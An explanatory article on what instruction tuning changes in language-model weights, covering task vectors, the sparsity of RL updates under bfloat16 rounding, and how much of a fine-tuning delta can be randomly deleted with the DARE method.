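# Sparsity and transferability of the weight changes made by instruction tuning

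## What changes in the weights when a base model becomes a chat model?

Instruction tuning is the training that turns a base language model into a chat model. A base model predicts how a text continues. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, because many texts on the web look like that. A chat model answers the question, holds a conversation and declines some requests. Both are functions that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a probability for each token that could come next. They usually differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the function computes.

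Most of a model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, x. A layer transforms this list by multiplying it by a weight matrix W to give Wx, and it does this several times with other simple operations in between. A model with seven billion weights has a couple of hundred such matrices. Tuning doesn't change their number or shape, so anyone who has both models can subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to see how much each one changed. Interpreting these changes is much harder than calculating them.

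### From pretraining to chat

In pretraining, a program runs the model on a batch of text and works out which way to shift each weight to make the tokens in that text more probable. It shifts all the weights a little, then repeats with the next batch, working through an enormous amount of text. This lowers the loss −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁), which is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each shift.

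Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on example prompts and responses. The amount of data varies widely. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used exactly 1,000 examples, while *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used about 80,000 pairs generated by GPT-4. After SFT usually comes preference tuning or reinforcement learning (RL), where the model learns from judgements of responses instead of copying example answers. DPO trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse response. PPO usually trains against a second model, which has been trained on such pairs to score responses. RL with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right.

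*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional pipeline as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). Some models skip a stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, and LIMA stopped after SFT. A measurement of what tuning does is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage it covers.

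In continual pretraining, developers continue next-token training of a base model on new text, often in another language. Huang and colleagues did this to Llama 2 13B, an English-centred model from Meta, with 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The result is still a base model. It and Meta's Llama 2 chat model were trained separately from the same Llama 2 base. To get a Chinese chat model the usual way, developers would have to repeat SFT and preference tuning with Chinese data.

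### The delta, and the idea of adding it

Write θ for all the weights of a model in one long list. The delta of a training stage is the weights after it minus the weights before it:

δ = θ(after) − θ(before)

ΔW is the same difference for a single matrix. The deltas of successive stages add up, so the delta from base model to chat model is the SFT delta plus the deltas of any later stages. The sum may lack a property that one stage's delta has. For example, if SFT changes nearly every weight and RL changes few, the sum still changes nearly every weight.

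Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, made the delta into something one can use. They fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the pretrained weights and called the difference a task vector, τ. One can add it to any model θ of the same architecture, with a scaling number λ that they chose on held-out data:

θ(new) = θ + λτ

If θ is the original pretrained model and λ is 1, this only gives back the fine-tuned model. Other choices are more interesting. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they instead subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude changed neither figure, so the drop in toxic outputs depended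 on the delta's direction, not only its size.

Adding task vectors also worked. Across eight image-classification tasks, a model with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. The researchers also used an analogy to build a classifier that tells positive from negative Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They started with the task vector of an Amazon review classifier, added the vector from next-word training on Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from the same training on Amazon text. For one mid-sized model, this modestly improved accuracy on Yelp, from 92.3% for the Amazon classifier alone to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on Yelp labels.

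A neural network is far from linear in its weights, so it is not obvious why this should work. *Task Arithmetic* offered mostly experiments, and theory came later, for example in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025). Huang and colleagues used the same construction on a larger scale. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its chat model to get a "chat vector", then added it to the continually pretrained version of that base, hoping to get a chat model without further tuning.

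### Why people look to the weights

Much of the interest in deltas comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues named. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for this kind of tuning) teaches it which formats to use with users. They argued that a rather small set of examples should therefore be enough, and tested this with the 1,000 examples of LIMA.

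*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sets two other kinds of argument beside this argument from data. One is that a good prompt can make a base model follow instructions with no change to the weights. The other, which the paper calls the parametric view, is that tuning needs to change only a few parameters. This view leads people to study the delta, partly because it can be measured exactly. If a few small adjustments are enough, it is natural to suppose that the model already had the ability. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to conclude from the behaviour of SFT deltas that SFT mainly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already has.

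Vergara-Browne and colleagues also complain that the hypothesis is imprecise, because nobody has specified what "knowledge" or "capabilities" cover. The evidence from weights has the same problem, since "a few small adjustments" can mean at least five different things.

### Five properties that people run together

A delta can be small. The usual measure compares the change in a matrix with the matrix itself:

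relative size = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The comparison is necessary. Yu and colleagues found that SFT deltas usually stay within 0.002, which sounds tiny, while deltas after continual pretraining reached about 0.03. But Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put a typical weight at about 0.01, so an entry at the edge of the SFT range would be a fifth of a typical weight.

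A delta can be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are exactly zero. For a model with n weights,

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / n

As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, this concerns only the update. A sparse delta on top of a dense model leaves a dense model.

A delta is deletable if the model keeps its trained behaviour after many of the delta's entries are set to zero. Yu and colleagues test this by dropping a random share p of the entries and multiplying the rest by 1/(1−p), so at p = 0.9 the remaining entries grow tenfold. Deletability differs from sparsity, which one can measure by counting the zeros in the delta without running the model. A delta with no zeros may still be deletable.

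Rank takes a little more explaining. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads off one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. The strengths of the pieces are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and then

rank = the number of singular values above zero

effective rank = the smallest k for which σ₁² + … + σₖ² makes up at least, say, 90% of the sum of all σᵢ²

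The 90% figure is a convention, and some authors use other formulas, so effective ranks from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same formula. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses fewer resources, fixes the rank in advance by writing ΔW as the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

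Last, a delta can be storable in few bits. Sparsity helps here (store only the entries that changed, and their positions) and so does low rank (store the two thin matrices), but there is also a way that needs neither, which is to store every entry very coarsely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take the idea to its limit and drop the delta altogether. They define the complexity of a task at score s, given a model θ, as

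C(task, s | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score s when it may use θ

The program may contain compressed weights, a prompt, or a few training examples on which it fine-tunes the model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on it. For models with 3 to 32 billion weights, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which were maths problems, translation and instruction following.

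### Two small deltas

Two deltas for a matrix with four rows and four columns show how far these properties come apart.

```
A =  0.01  0     0     0          B =  0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
     0     0.01  0     0               0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
     0     0     0.01  0               0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
     0     0     0     0.01            0.01  0.01  0.01  0.01
```

A changes four of the sixteen weights, so its update sparsity is 75%, but it has full rank. It adds 1% of each input number to the matching output number, which gives four independent effects, each with singular value 0.01. All four are needed to reach 90% of the sum of the squared singular values, so the effective rank is also 4.

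B changes every weight, so its update sparsity is zero, but its rank is only 1. It sums the four input numbers and adds 1% of the total to each output, which is a single effect with singular value 0.04. Sparsity and low rank therefore don't imply each other. B is also twice the size of A (0.04 against 0.02 in ‖·‖), although no entry in either is larger than 0.01.

Flipping some of the signs in B so that the rows are + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + keeps the size at 0.04 and leaves no entry zero, but it raises the rank to 4, with four equal singular values of 0.02. This matrix is neither sparse nor low-rank, yet it still takes very little storage because it can be recorded as sixteen signs and the number 0.01.

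B also shows why effective rank is needed. Adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of B raises its rank from 1 to 4, though the first singular value still accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of squares. Real training leaves similarly tiny perturbations throughout the weights, so a report that a delta has "full rank" may only reflect their presence.

### How bfloat16 rounds

Update sparsity looks like the simplest of the five to measure because it only requires counting the weights that changed, but the count depends on how the weights are stored. Most released models come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale (which power of two) and seven for the digits. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are narrow near zero and double at every power of two.

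Bfloat16 stores a weight of 0.01 as about 0.01001, and the neighbouring values it can hold are about 0.00995 and 0.01007. If training adds 0.00001, the exact result is 0.01002, which rounds back to 0.01001, so the stored weight doesn't change. Reaching the next value takes a change of more than about 0.00003.

In general, the gap around a weight w is between |w|/256 and |w|/128, and rounding erases any change smaller than half the gap. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, states that a change below |w|/512 therefore always disappears, and one between |w|/512 and |w|/256 disappears for some weights. Other papers use |w|/256 as an approximate cutoff. An update of 0.00001 cannot alter any weight above about 0.004.

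Updates in tuning are about this size. The standard optimizer, Adam, rescales its steps so that each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, almost regardless of the size of the gradient, the computed push on that weight. The learning rate for LIMA started at 0.00001 and fell to a tenth of that. Miahi and Belilovsky take 0.000003 as typical for RL. They calculate that one step of that size is too small to register on any weight above about 0.0008, and that 97.6% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one model they examined, are above that threshold.

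Whether these steps are lost for good depends on the training program. Most programs keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where the steps accumulate, and round only when they produce the bfloat16 version. A weight of 0.01 that moves by 0.000003 in the same direction each time crosses to the next bfloat16 value at about the eleventh step. Real steps partly cancel, and *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives an estimate of 50 to 200 steps between crossings for a small Qwen model at a learning rate of 0.000001. Without the 32-bit copy, each small step is rounded away immediately, so the steps cannot accumulate.

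A weight whose stored value is the same before and after training may still have received updates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at every step. Many of the resulting updates were too small to change the stored value, or later updates reversed them.

Measured sparsity also depends on the rule for deciding whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, a common default tolerance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance makes no sense for a format whose gaps depend on the size of the number. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has doubled, passing over more than a hundred bfloat16 values, but the fixed rule counts it as unchanged. When both models are in bfloat16, the rule never counts an unchanged weight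 as changed, but it can miss real changes to weights below about 0.002, which makes the update look sparser than it is. Zhu and colleagues instead call a weight unchanged when the difference is at most a thousandth of the larger of the two values. Distinct bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than that, so their test in effect checks whether the stored bits are identical.

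## How large is the change, and how many weights move?

### A few percent of the base weights

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, compared the base and chat versions of a range of open models. For each weight matrix they calculated

σ = Σ|W(base) − W(chat)| / (Σ|W(base)| + Σ|W(chat)|)

where the sums run over all the entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, σ averages 0.016, and the paper accordingly puts the difference at less than 2%. The denominator counts both models, though, so it is about twice the size of the base weights. Relative to the base weights alone, the change is about 3.2%. Every model that Wu and colleagues measured had a σ below 0.05, which corresponds to a change of less than about 10%, and larger models had smaller gaps.

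This differs from the relative size ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ because σ sums absolute values instead of squares. The two measures agree if the changes are distributed in the same way as the weights. If a few entries changed by a lot, the squared measure would be larger.

Miahi and Belilovsky report that the weights of Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller related model, average about 0.015 in absolute value. If the 8B model is similar, tuning changed a typical weight by about 0.0005. That is about eight times the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.015, so rounding does little to obscure the change.

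The size of a weight change alone is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained the base and chat versions of Qwen3 8B on the same examples. Before the first training step, the chat model's loss was 22.6% higher than the base model's and its gradient was 3.25 times as large, although the two models' weights are close. By contrast, the random vector that Ilharco and colleagues added to GPT-2 was as large as their toxicity vector but had almost no effect.

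These measurements date from 2025. Outsiders can extend them to newer models only if the developer releases both the base and chat versions. Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, were released without a base version.

### Counting the weights that moved

An average change of 3% could mean that every weight moved by about 3%, or that a tenth of them moved by about 30%. To find out how many weights move, Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models from before and after RL and measured the share of weights whose stored values matched to within 0.00001. Their definition of RL includes methods such as DPO that train on a fixed set of judgements.

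In the main results, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The lowest figure is for DeepSeekMath 7B after GRPO, a form of RL that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The highest is for Eurus 7B after KTO, which trains on responses marked as good or bad. Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 81.4% of its weights through DPO. By contrast, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same in the SFT stages that the researchers checked, including Tulu's own.

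RL can leave most weights unchanged even when it doesn't follow SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero left 86.0% of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of RL. ORPO, another preference method, left 76.9% unchanged when applied directly to the base version of Mistral 7B. A second ORPO model, reported in the paper's appendix, kept only 53.2% unchanged, which is below the range in the main results.

The changes are spread across the layers. Nearly all the matrices have a similar share of unchanged weights, and the updates are close to full rank. Only the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, barely change.

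Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether they could train only the weights that change. They ran ordinary training and noted which weights had changed by the end. Then they repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but at every step they set the gradient to zero for each weight that hadn't changed the first time. They did this for DPO on Tulu 3 8B, and for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards the intermediate steps of a solution, on a Qwen maths model. The restricted runs did slightly better than the full ones. The DPO model averaged 41.9 on five benchmarks, against 40.3 for full training, and the PRIME model solved 72.2% of 500 maths problems, against 69.8%.

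The paper also describes the restricted and full models as nearly identical. Their weights match at 94.0% after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME, and all of them match within a tolerance of 0.0001. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both runs leave the weights outside the chosen subset unchanged, so those weights match automatically.

If the DPO run left about 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released model, then the restricted run reproduced roughly two thirds of the weights that could have differed. A tolerance of 0.0001 is also very loose for these runs, because at their peak learning rate of 0.0000005 a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in one direction to move that far. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the other weights could stay fixed.

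The penalty that many RL methods apply when the model drifts from its starting point doesn't seem to explain why RL changes so few weights. GRPO on Qwen2.5 7B left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Short training doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the unchanged share during a PRIME run fell at first and then levelled off at around 80%.

Mukherjee and colleagues favour the explanation that RL trains on text close to what the model would write anyway. They reason that if the model already gives a response a high probability, learning from it should require little change. Ordinary SFT uses answers that people or other models wrote. To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, they looked at SFT on a model's own answers, filtered to keep the good ones. This left 91.2% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math 7B unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar data,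 without prior SFT on that data, left only about 7% unchanged.

So the sparsity isn't unique to RL. It is less clear whether the closeness of the data causes it. The ORPO model was trained from base Mistral on a fixed set of preferences, with no SFT first. If closeness were the cause, its update should have been dense, but it wasn't. Several comparisons also use released models whose developers chose different learning rates and training lengths, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources for fully controlled experiments.

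### What a fixed tolerance misses

The 0.00001 tolerance misses some changes to weights below about 0.002 because neighbouring bfloat16 values there are less than 0.00001 apart. Around 0.0015, the gap is 0.0000076, so a move to the next value isn't counted. Just above 0.002, the gap is 0.000015, so the same move is counted. Below about 0.001, even a move of two values isn't counted.

In the appendix to their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which for nearly all weights effectively requires the stored values to be identical.

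| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The figures for some models hardly change, but the figure for Eurus 7B, the sparsest in the original list, falls by 24 points. PPO turns out to have altered nearly half of the weights in the Math-Shepherd model.

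Zhu and colleagues applied their bfloat16 test to a mostly newer set of models and found 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In one of their cleaner comparisons, both models started from the base version of Qwen3 14B. The SFT model kept 18.8% of its weights unchanged and the RL model kept 68.3%. Five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model kept between 36.3% and 53.8%. The two lowest of these figures come from ProRL, a project that continued RL for thousands of steps on a broad mixture of tasks.

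A later paper, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also measured one of those five models, the maths model DeepScaleR. It used the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and found 77.4% of the weights unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. The choice of tolerance probably can't explain the whole difference, because it only affects weights below about 0.002. Miahi and Belilovsky's statistics for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model of the same family and size, suggest that only slightly more than 5% of the weights are that small. The two groups may also have converted the model files differently. A 24-point disagreement about the same pair of public models is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

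The contrast between SFT and RL holds up better, but it has exceptions. Wu, Li and colleagues list an SFT model that kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model that kept only 46.5% unchanged.

### Steps too small to store

Rounding can hide many steps in a row. Near a weight of 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. When RL starts from a released bfloat16 model, each weight begins exactly on one of these values, so its 32-bit copy has to move half the gap, about 0.000061, before the stored bfloat16 value changes. With steps of 0.000003, all in the same direction, that takes about 20 steps.

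| Weight | Gap between bfloat16 values | Step at which the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1st |
| 0.0015 | 0.0000076 | 2nd |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 11th |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 21st |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 1,303rd |

The last row may explain why the normalization layers barely change, since their weights tend to be much larger than those in the matrices.

Steps rarely all go the same way. If they went up and down at random, the typical distance after n steps would be √n times one step, so our weight of 0.02 would need about 400 steps instead of 20. The number of steps also depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.0000005, the peak rate in the Tulu DPO run, the same weight needs 123 steps in one direction or about 15,000 random ones. At 0.00001, the rate at which LIMA's training started, it needs 7 in one direction or about 37 random ones. SFT at the higher rate would therefore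 look denser than RL at the lower one even if both pushed on the weights in the same way.

Could Adam take much larger steps than the learning rate suggests? It keeps a running average m of the recent gradients for each weight and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how long these averages remember. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, and the only slack comes from v having a longer memory than m. Miahi and Belilovsky use this to derive a long-run limit:

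|Δw| ≤ η · √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

With the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is ten times the learning rate. With 0.9 and 0.95, which the developers of Llama and DeepSeek models use, it is 1.41 times. The tenfold limit is hard to approach. The researchers constructed a history of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a burst of large ones, and the step peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate. A constant gradient gives a step equal to the learning rate.

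Miahi and Belilovsky then used GRPO to train five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.000003. On average, a training step left about 99% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, although nearly every weight received a gradient. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made their training unstable, so at the rates that work for RL, rounding keeps most single-step updates from showing up in the bfloat16 weights.

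That 99% describes a single step, so it isn't comparable with the figures for whole training runs. If each step changed 1% of the weights, chosen at random, 400 steps would change about 98% of them. Real runs change the same weights repeatedly. Mukherjee and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run and found that about 7% of the weights changed from one to the next. If each 7% had been chosen at random, more than three quarters of the weights would have changed during the run. The researchers counted only 28%, made up of 20% that ended with a new value and 8% that changed and then returned to their original value.

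They took the remaining 72% to be weights that training never touched. Comparing stored values can't establish that, and the dense gradients in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs make it unlikely. To test this, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL so that more of the hidden steps would change the stored values, and the sparsity largely disappeared. Both papers also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that sparsity mostly or entirely vanishes when the weights are in 32-bit precision. Zhu and colleagues add that the extra precision did not improve task performance.

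Rounding explains only part of the sparsity, because the training program's 32-bit copy of the weights accumulates the small steps. If RL pushed every weight steadily in one direction, a few hundred steps would carry almost all of them to a new stored value. Zhu and colleagues therefore think the sparsity results from a bias in which weights RL updates, and that rounding amplifies it. On their account, each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, the pretrained model's structure determines which weights absorb that change, and rounding to bfloat16 hides the small movements in the other weights.

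Freezing a weight whose stored value would have ended up where it began is a mild intervention, because the model computes its outputs from the stored values. We would therefore expect the earlier restricted runs to succeed on either account. The explanation based on familiar data needs some adjustment, because with Adam a small gradient doesn't by itself produce a small step. Training on a response to which the model already assigns high probability can still move the weights. Familiar data might instead produce gradients that keep changing sign, so that the steps cancel.

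The sparsity is a surface effect, but it is real in the released model. Many stored weights are the same as before training, and movements that never reach the stored weights don't affect the model's outputs. When RL training and text generation run on separate machines, the trainer has to keep sending out new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the values that changed, which cuts each transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiving machines still reconstruct exactly the same weights.

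### The same positions, different directions

Separate RL runs tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B twice with DPO, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data and a different seed. Of the weights changed in one of these runs, 59.1% also changed in the other, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. In the other direction, the overlap was 33.2%, compared with 12.9% expected by chance.

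Zhu and colleagues found something similar in their five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of positions that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. This ratio was 0.55 to 0.60 for the matrices in one middle layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed positions form stripes along whole rows or columns of the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The stripes appear early in training and persist as more weights change.

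Both comparisons with chance assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Rounding makes that assumption doubtful, because a small weight needs far fewer steps to reach a new stored value. All runs from the same starting model share the same small weights, so some overlap would appear even if the runs had nothing else in common. Zhu and colleagues report that the overlap disappears when they rotate the matrices without changing the model's function, which they interpret as evidence that the pretrained structure guides the updates. But a rotation also changes which weights are small, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations. Calculating the chance level among weights of similar size would help distinguish them.

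Changing the same weights doesn't mean changing them in the same way. For two deltas, the cosine similarity is

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = Σ δ₁ᵢ·δ₂ᵢ / (‖δ₁‖ · ‖δ₂‖)

The cosine between two weight changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two runs change the same four weights, one by (+, +, −, −) and the other by (+, −, +, −), with every change equally large. The positions overlap completely, but the cosine is 0 because the runs agree on two signs and disagree on the other two.

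Wu, Li and colleagues found this sort of pattern when they compared two pairs of RL models layer by layer, one pair descended from the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model and the other from Qwen2.5-Math 7B. In both pairs, the two models' deltas were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. The researchers suggest that each RL run finds its own shortcut to the same ability. Most of each delta may also be noise specific to the run, while a small shared part produces much of the improvement. Nearly perpendicular deltas are consistent with this, because the cosine between two random deltas of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is typically around 0.0002, so a value of 0.02 would look like zero on a plot and still be far above chance.

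They also merged models by combining their deltas. With two 7-billion-weight RL models, every merging method they tried gave lower accuracy on grade-school maths problems than the average of the two originals, whereas merging two SFT models improved accuracy. That fits the idea that separate RL updates are hard to combine, but the SFT models started from a low accuracy and had more room to improve. The cosine comparison also covers only RL models, so it doesn't show that SFT updates are better aligned.

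### From base model to chat model

Most chat models go through SFT, and that stage determines how sparse the full delta is. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 6.8% of the weights stayed the same in an SFT model built on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO on Tulu 3 8B, which has the same base, then left 76% to 81% unchanged. If the two stages change weights independently of each other and DPO rarely restores an original value, only about 5% of the weights are the same in the base and final models. For Klear-Reasoner 8B, Zhu and colleagues report that SFT left 0.6% unchanged and the RL that followed left 69.5% unchanged, which gives about 0.4% overall on the same assumptions.

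The usual pipeline for turning a base model into a chat model therefore changes nearly all of the weights, typically by a few percent. Fewer weights change in models that skip SFT, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or the two models that Zhu and colleagues examined after RL on the base version of Qwen3 8B, in which about 80% of the weights were unchanged.

Tulu's developers released the model after each stage, so anyone can measure the SFT and DPO deltas separately. When only the base and final chat models are public, subtracting one from the other gives a single dense delta, in which the sparse change from RL can't be distinguished.

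## How much of the change can be deleted?

Turning a base model into a chat model usually changes nearly every weight, but the chat model may not need all of these changes. Yu and colleagues tested this by undoing a random selection of them and checking whether the model still worked. They called the method DARE, short for "drop and rescale".

### Dropping and rescaling

DARE sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, independently of the others, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p).

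To see why this could work, take a single output number of a layer. Tuning changes it by

s = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cⱼ = Δwⱼ·xⱼ

Each contribution cⱼ is the change in one weight times the input number it acts on. DARE turns cⱼ into cⱼ/(1−p) with probability 1−p and into 0 with probability p, so its average value is

(1−p) · cⱼ/(1−p) + p · 0 = cⱼ

The average of the whole sum is therefore still s, whatever the value of p. Yu and colleagues give this argument and call it a rough proof. Its weakness, as Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, point out, is that the average runs over many random draws, while the model has to work with one. We also need to know how far a single draw typically lands from the average. The variance of one contribution is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

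(1−p) · cⱼ²/(1−p)² − cⱼ² = cⱼ² · p/(1−p)

The deletions are independent, so the variances add up:

variance of the error = p/(1−p) · (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

Suppose an output has 4,096 contributions, all of size c. At p = 0.9 the factor p/(1−p) is 9, so the typical error is √(9 × 4,096) · c = 192c. If all the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 4,096c and the error is about 5% of the signal. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, typically leaving 64c, and the error is three times the signal.

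Deletion can therefore succeed if many contributions push in the same direction, even if they are spread across different outputs and layers. Their small effects may all push the model towards the same answer, while the random errors partly cancel. The error also grows in proportion to the size of the delta, so if the delta is small compared with the base weights, the model may tolerate an error that is large compared with the delta.

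### What survives

Yu and colleagues tested DARE on the Wizard models, a family of fine-tuned Llama models. WizardLM follows general instructions, WizardMath solves maths problems and WizardCoder writes programs. Most of them did about as well as before with 90% of the delta deleted. With 99% deleted, WizardMath 70B still worked on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but the 7B and 13B versions failed.

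The researchers conclude that larger models tolerate more deletion. Wider layers explain little of this, because the layers of Llama 2 70B are twice as wide as those of the 7B model, which would reduce the relative error of same-sign contributions by a factor of only √2.

The 90% result has one important exception. WizardLM 70B, the closest of the three to a general chat model, did much worse at that rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. Yu and colleagues suggest that this task is harder and makes the entries of the delta depend on each other more, but they didn't test this explanation.

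Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeltaDQ*, measured the decline in finer steps. They also tried the obvious alternative to random deletion, which is to keep the largest entries. These are their accuracies for WizardMath 7B, which scores 55.5% with its full delta:

| Share of the delta deleted | DARE | Keeping the largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 75% | 51.7% | 45.7% |
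| 87.5% | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| 93.8% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| 96.9% | 46.1% | 2.3% |
| 98.4% | 29.9% | 0.3% |
| 99.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Deleting about 90% of the change lowers this model's score by five to seven points. WizardMath 70B lost less than one point at 93.8%, and the 34B WizardCoder lost about one.

Keeping only the largest entries works much worse than DARE, even though it gives a much smaller squared error. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest tenth account for 44% of the delta's squared size, so deleting the rest gives a squared error of 56%. DARE's average squared error at the same deletion rate is nine times the squared size of the whole delta. But the largest tenth account for only 26% of the entries' total absolute size, so where contributions push in the same direction, keeping only the largest shrinks their combined effect by about three quarters everywhere.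 DARE's error has no such bias, so more of it cancels. DARE's advantage therefore suggests that the tuned behaviour comes from many small contributions that push the same way.

Rescaling matters for the same reason, since deleting 90% of the delta without it leaves only about a tenth of the delta's effect. Yu and colleagues compared the vectors inside WizardMath 7B before and after deleting 90%. The cosine similarity between the two sets stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it. Without rescaling, deleting even 30% or 40% noticeably worsened results.

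Rescaling doesn't help the method that keeps the largest entries. After the smallest 70% of entries in the weight change were deleted from 7B models, multiplying the rest by 1/(1−p), where p is the fraction deleted, cut the GSM8K score from 46.7 to 0.4. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest 30% hold 58% of the total absolute size, so multiplying them by 3.3 raises the total to about twice its original value.

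### Where random deletion fails

The clearest failure is WizardCoder, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Yu and colleagues recalculated the 13B WizardCoder's delta from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, so that the delta included the code training, and then deleted 10% of the delta. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 63.41 to 0.

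The tuned model is the same in both cases, and only the model subtracted from it differs. Entries in the delta from Code Llama are usually within 0.0002 of zero, while many in the delta from Llama 2 exceed 0.01 in size. The reported distributions suggest that the Llama 2 entries are typically about 200 times as large. By the variance formula, deleting 10% of the entries gives an error of a third of an entry's size, and deleting 90% gives an error of three times its size. Deleting 10% of the larger delta therefore produces roughly 20 times as much error as deleting 90% of the smaller one.

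Deleting the tuned weights themselves, rather than the changes to them, fails in much the same way. Deleting 10% of WizardMath 13B's weights lowered its GSM8K score from 64.2 to 0.4.

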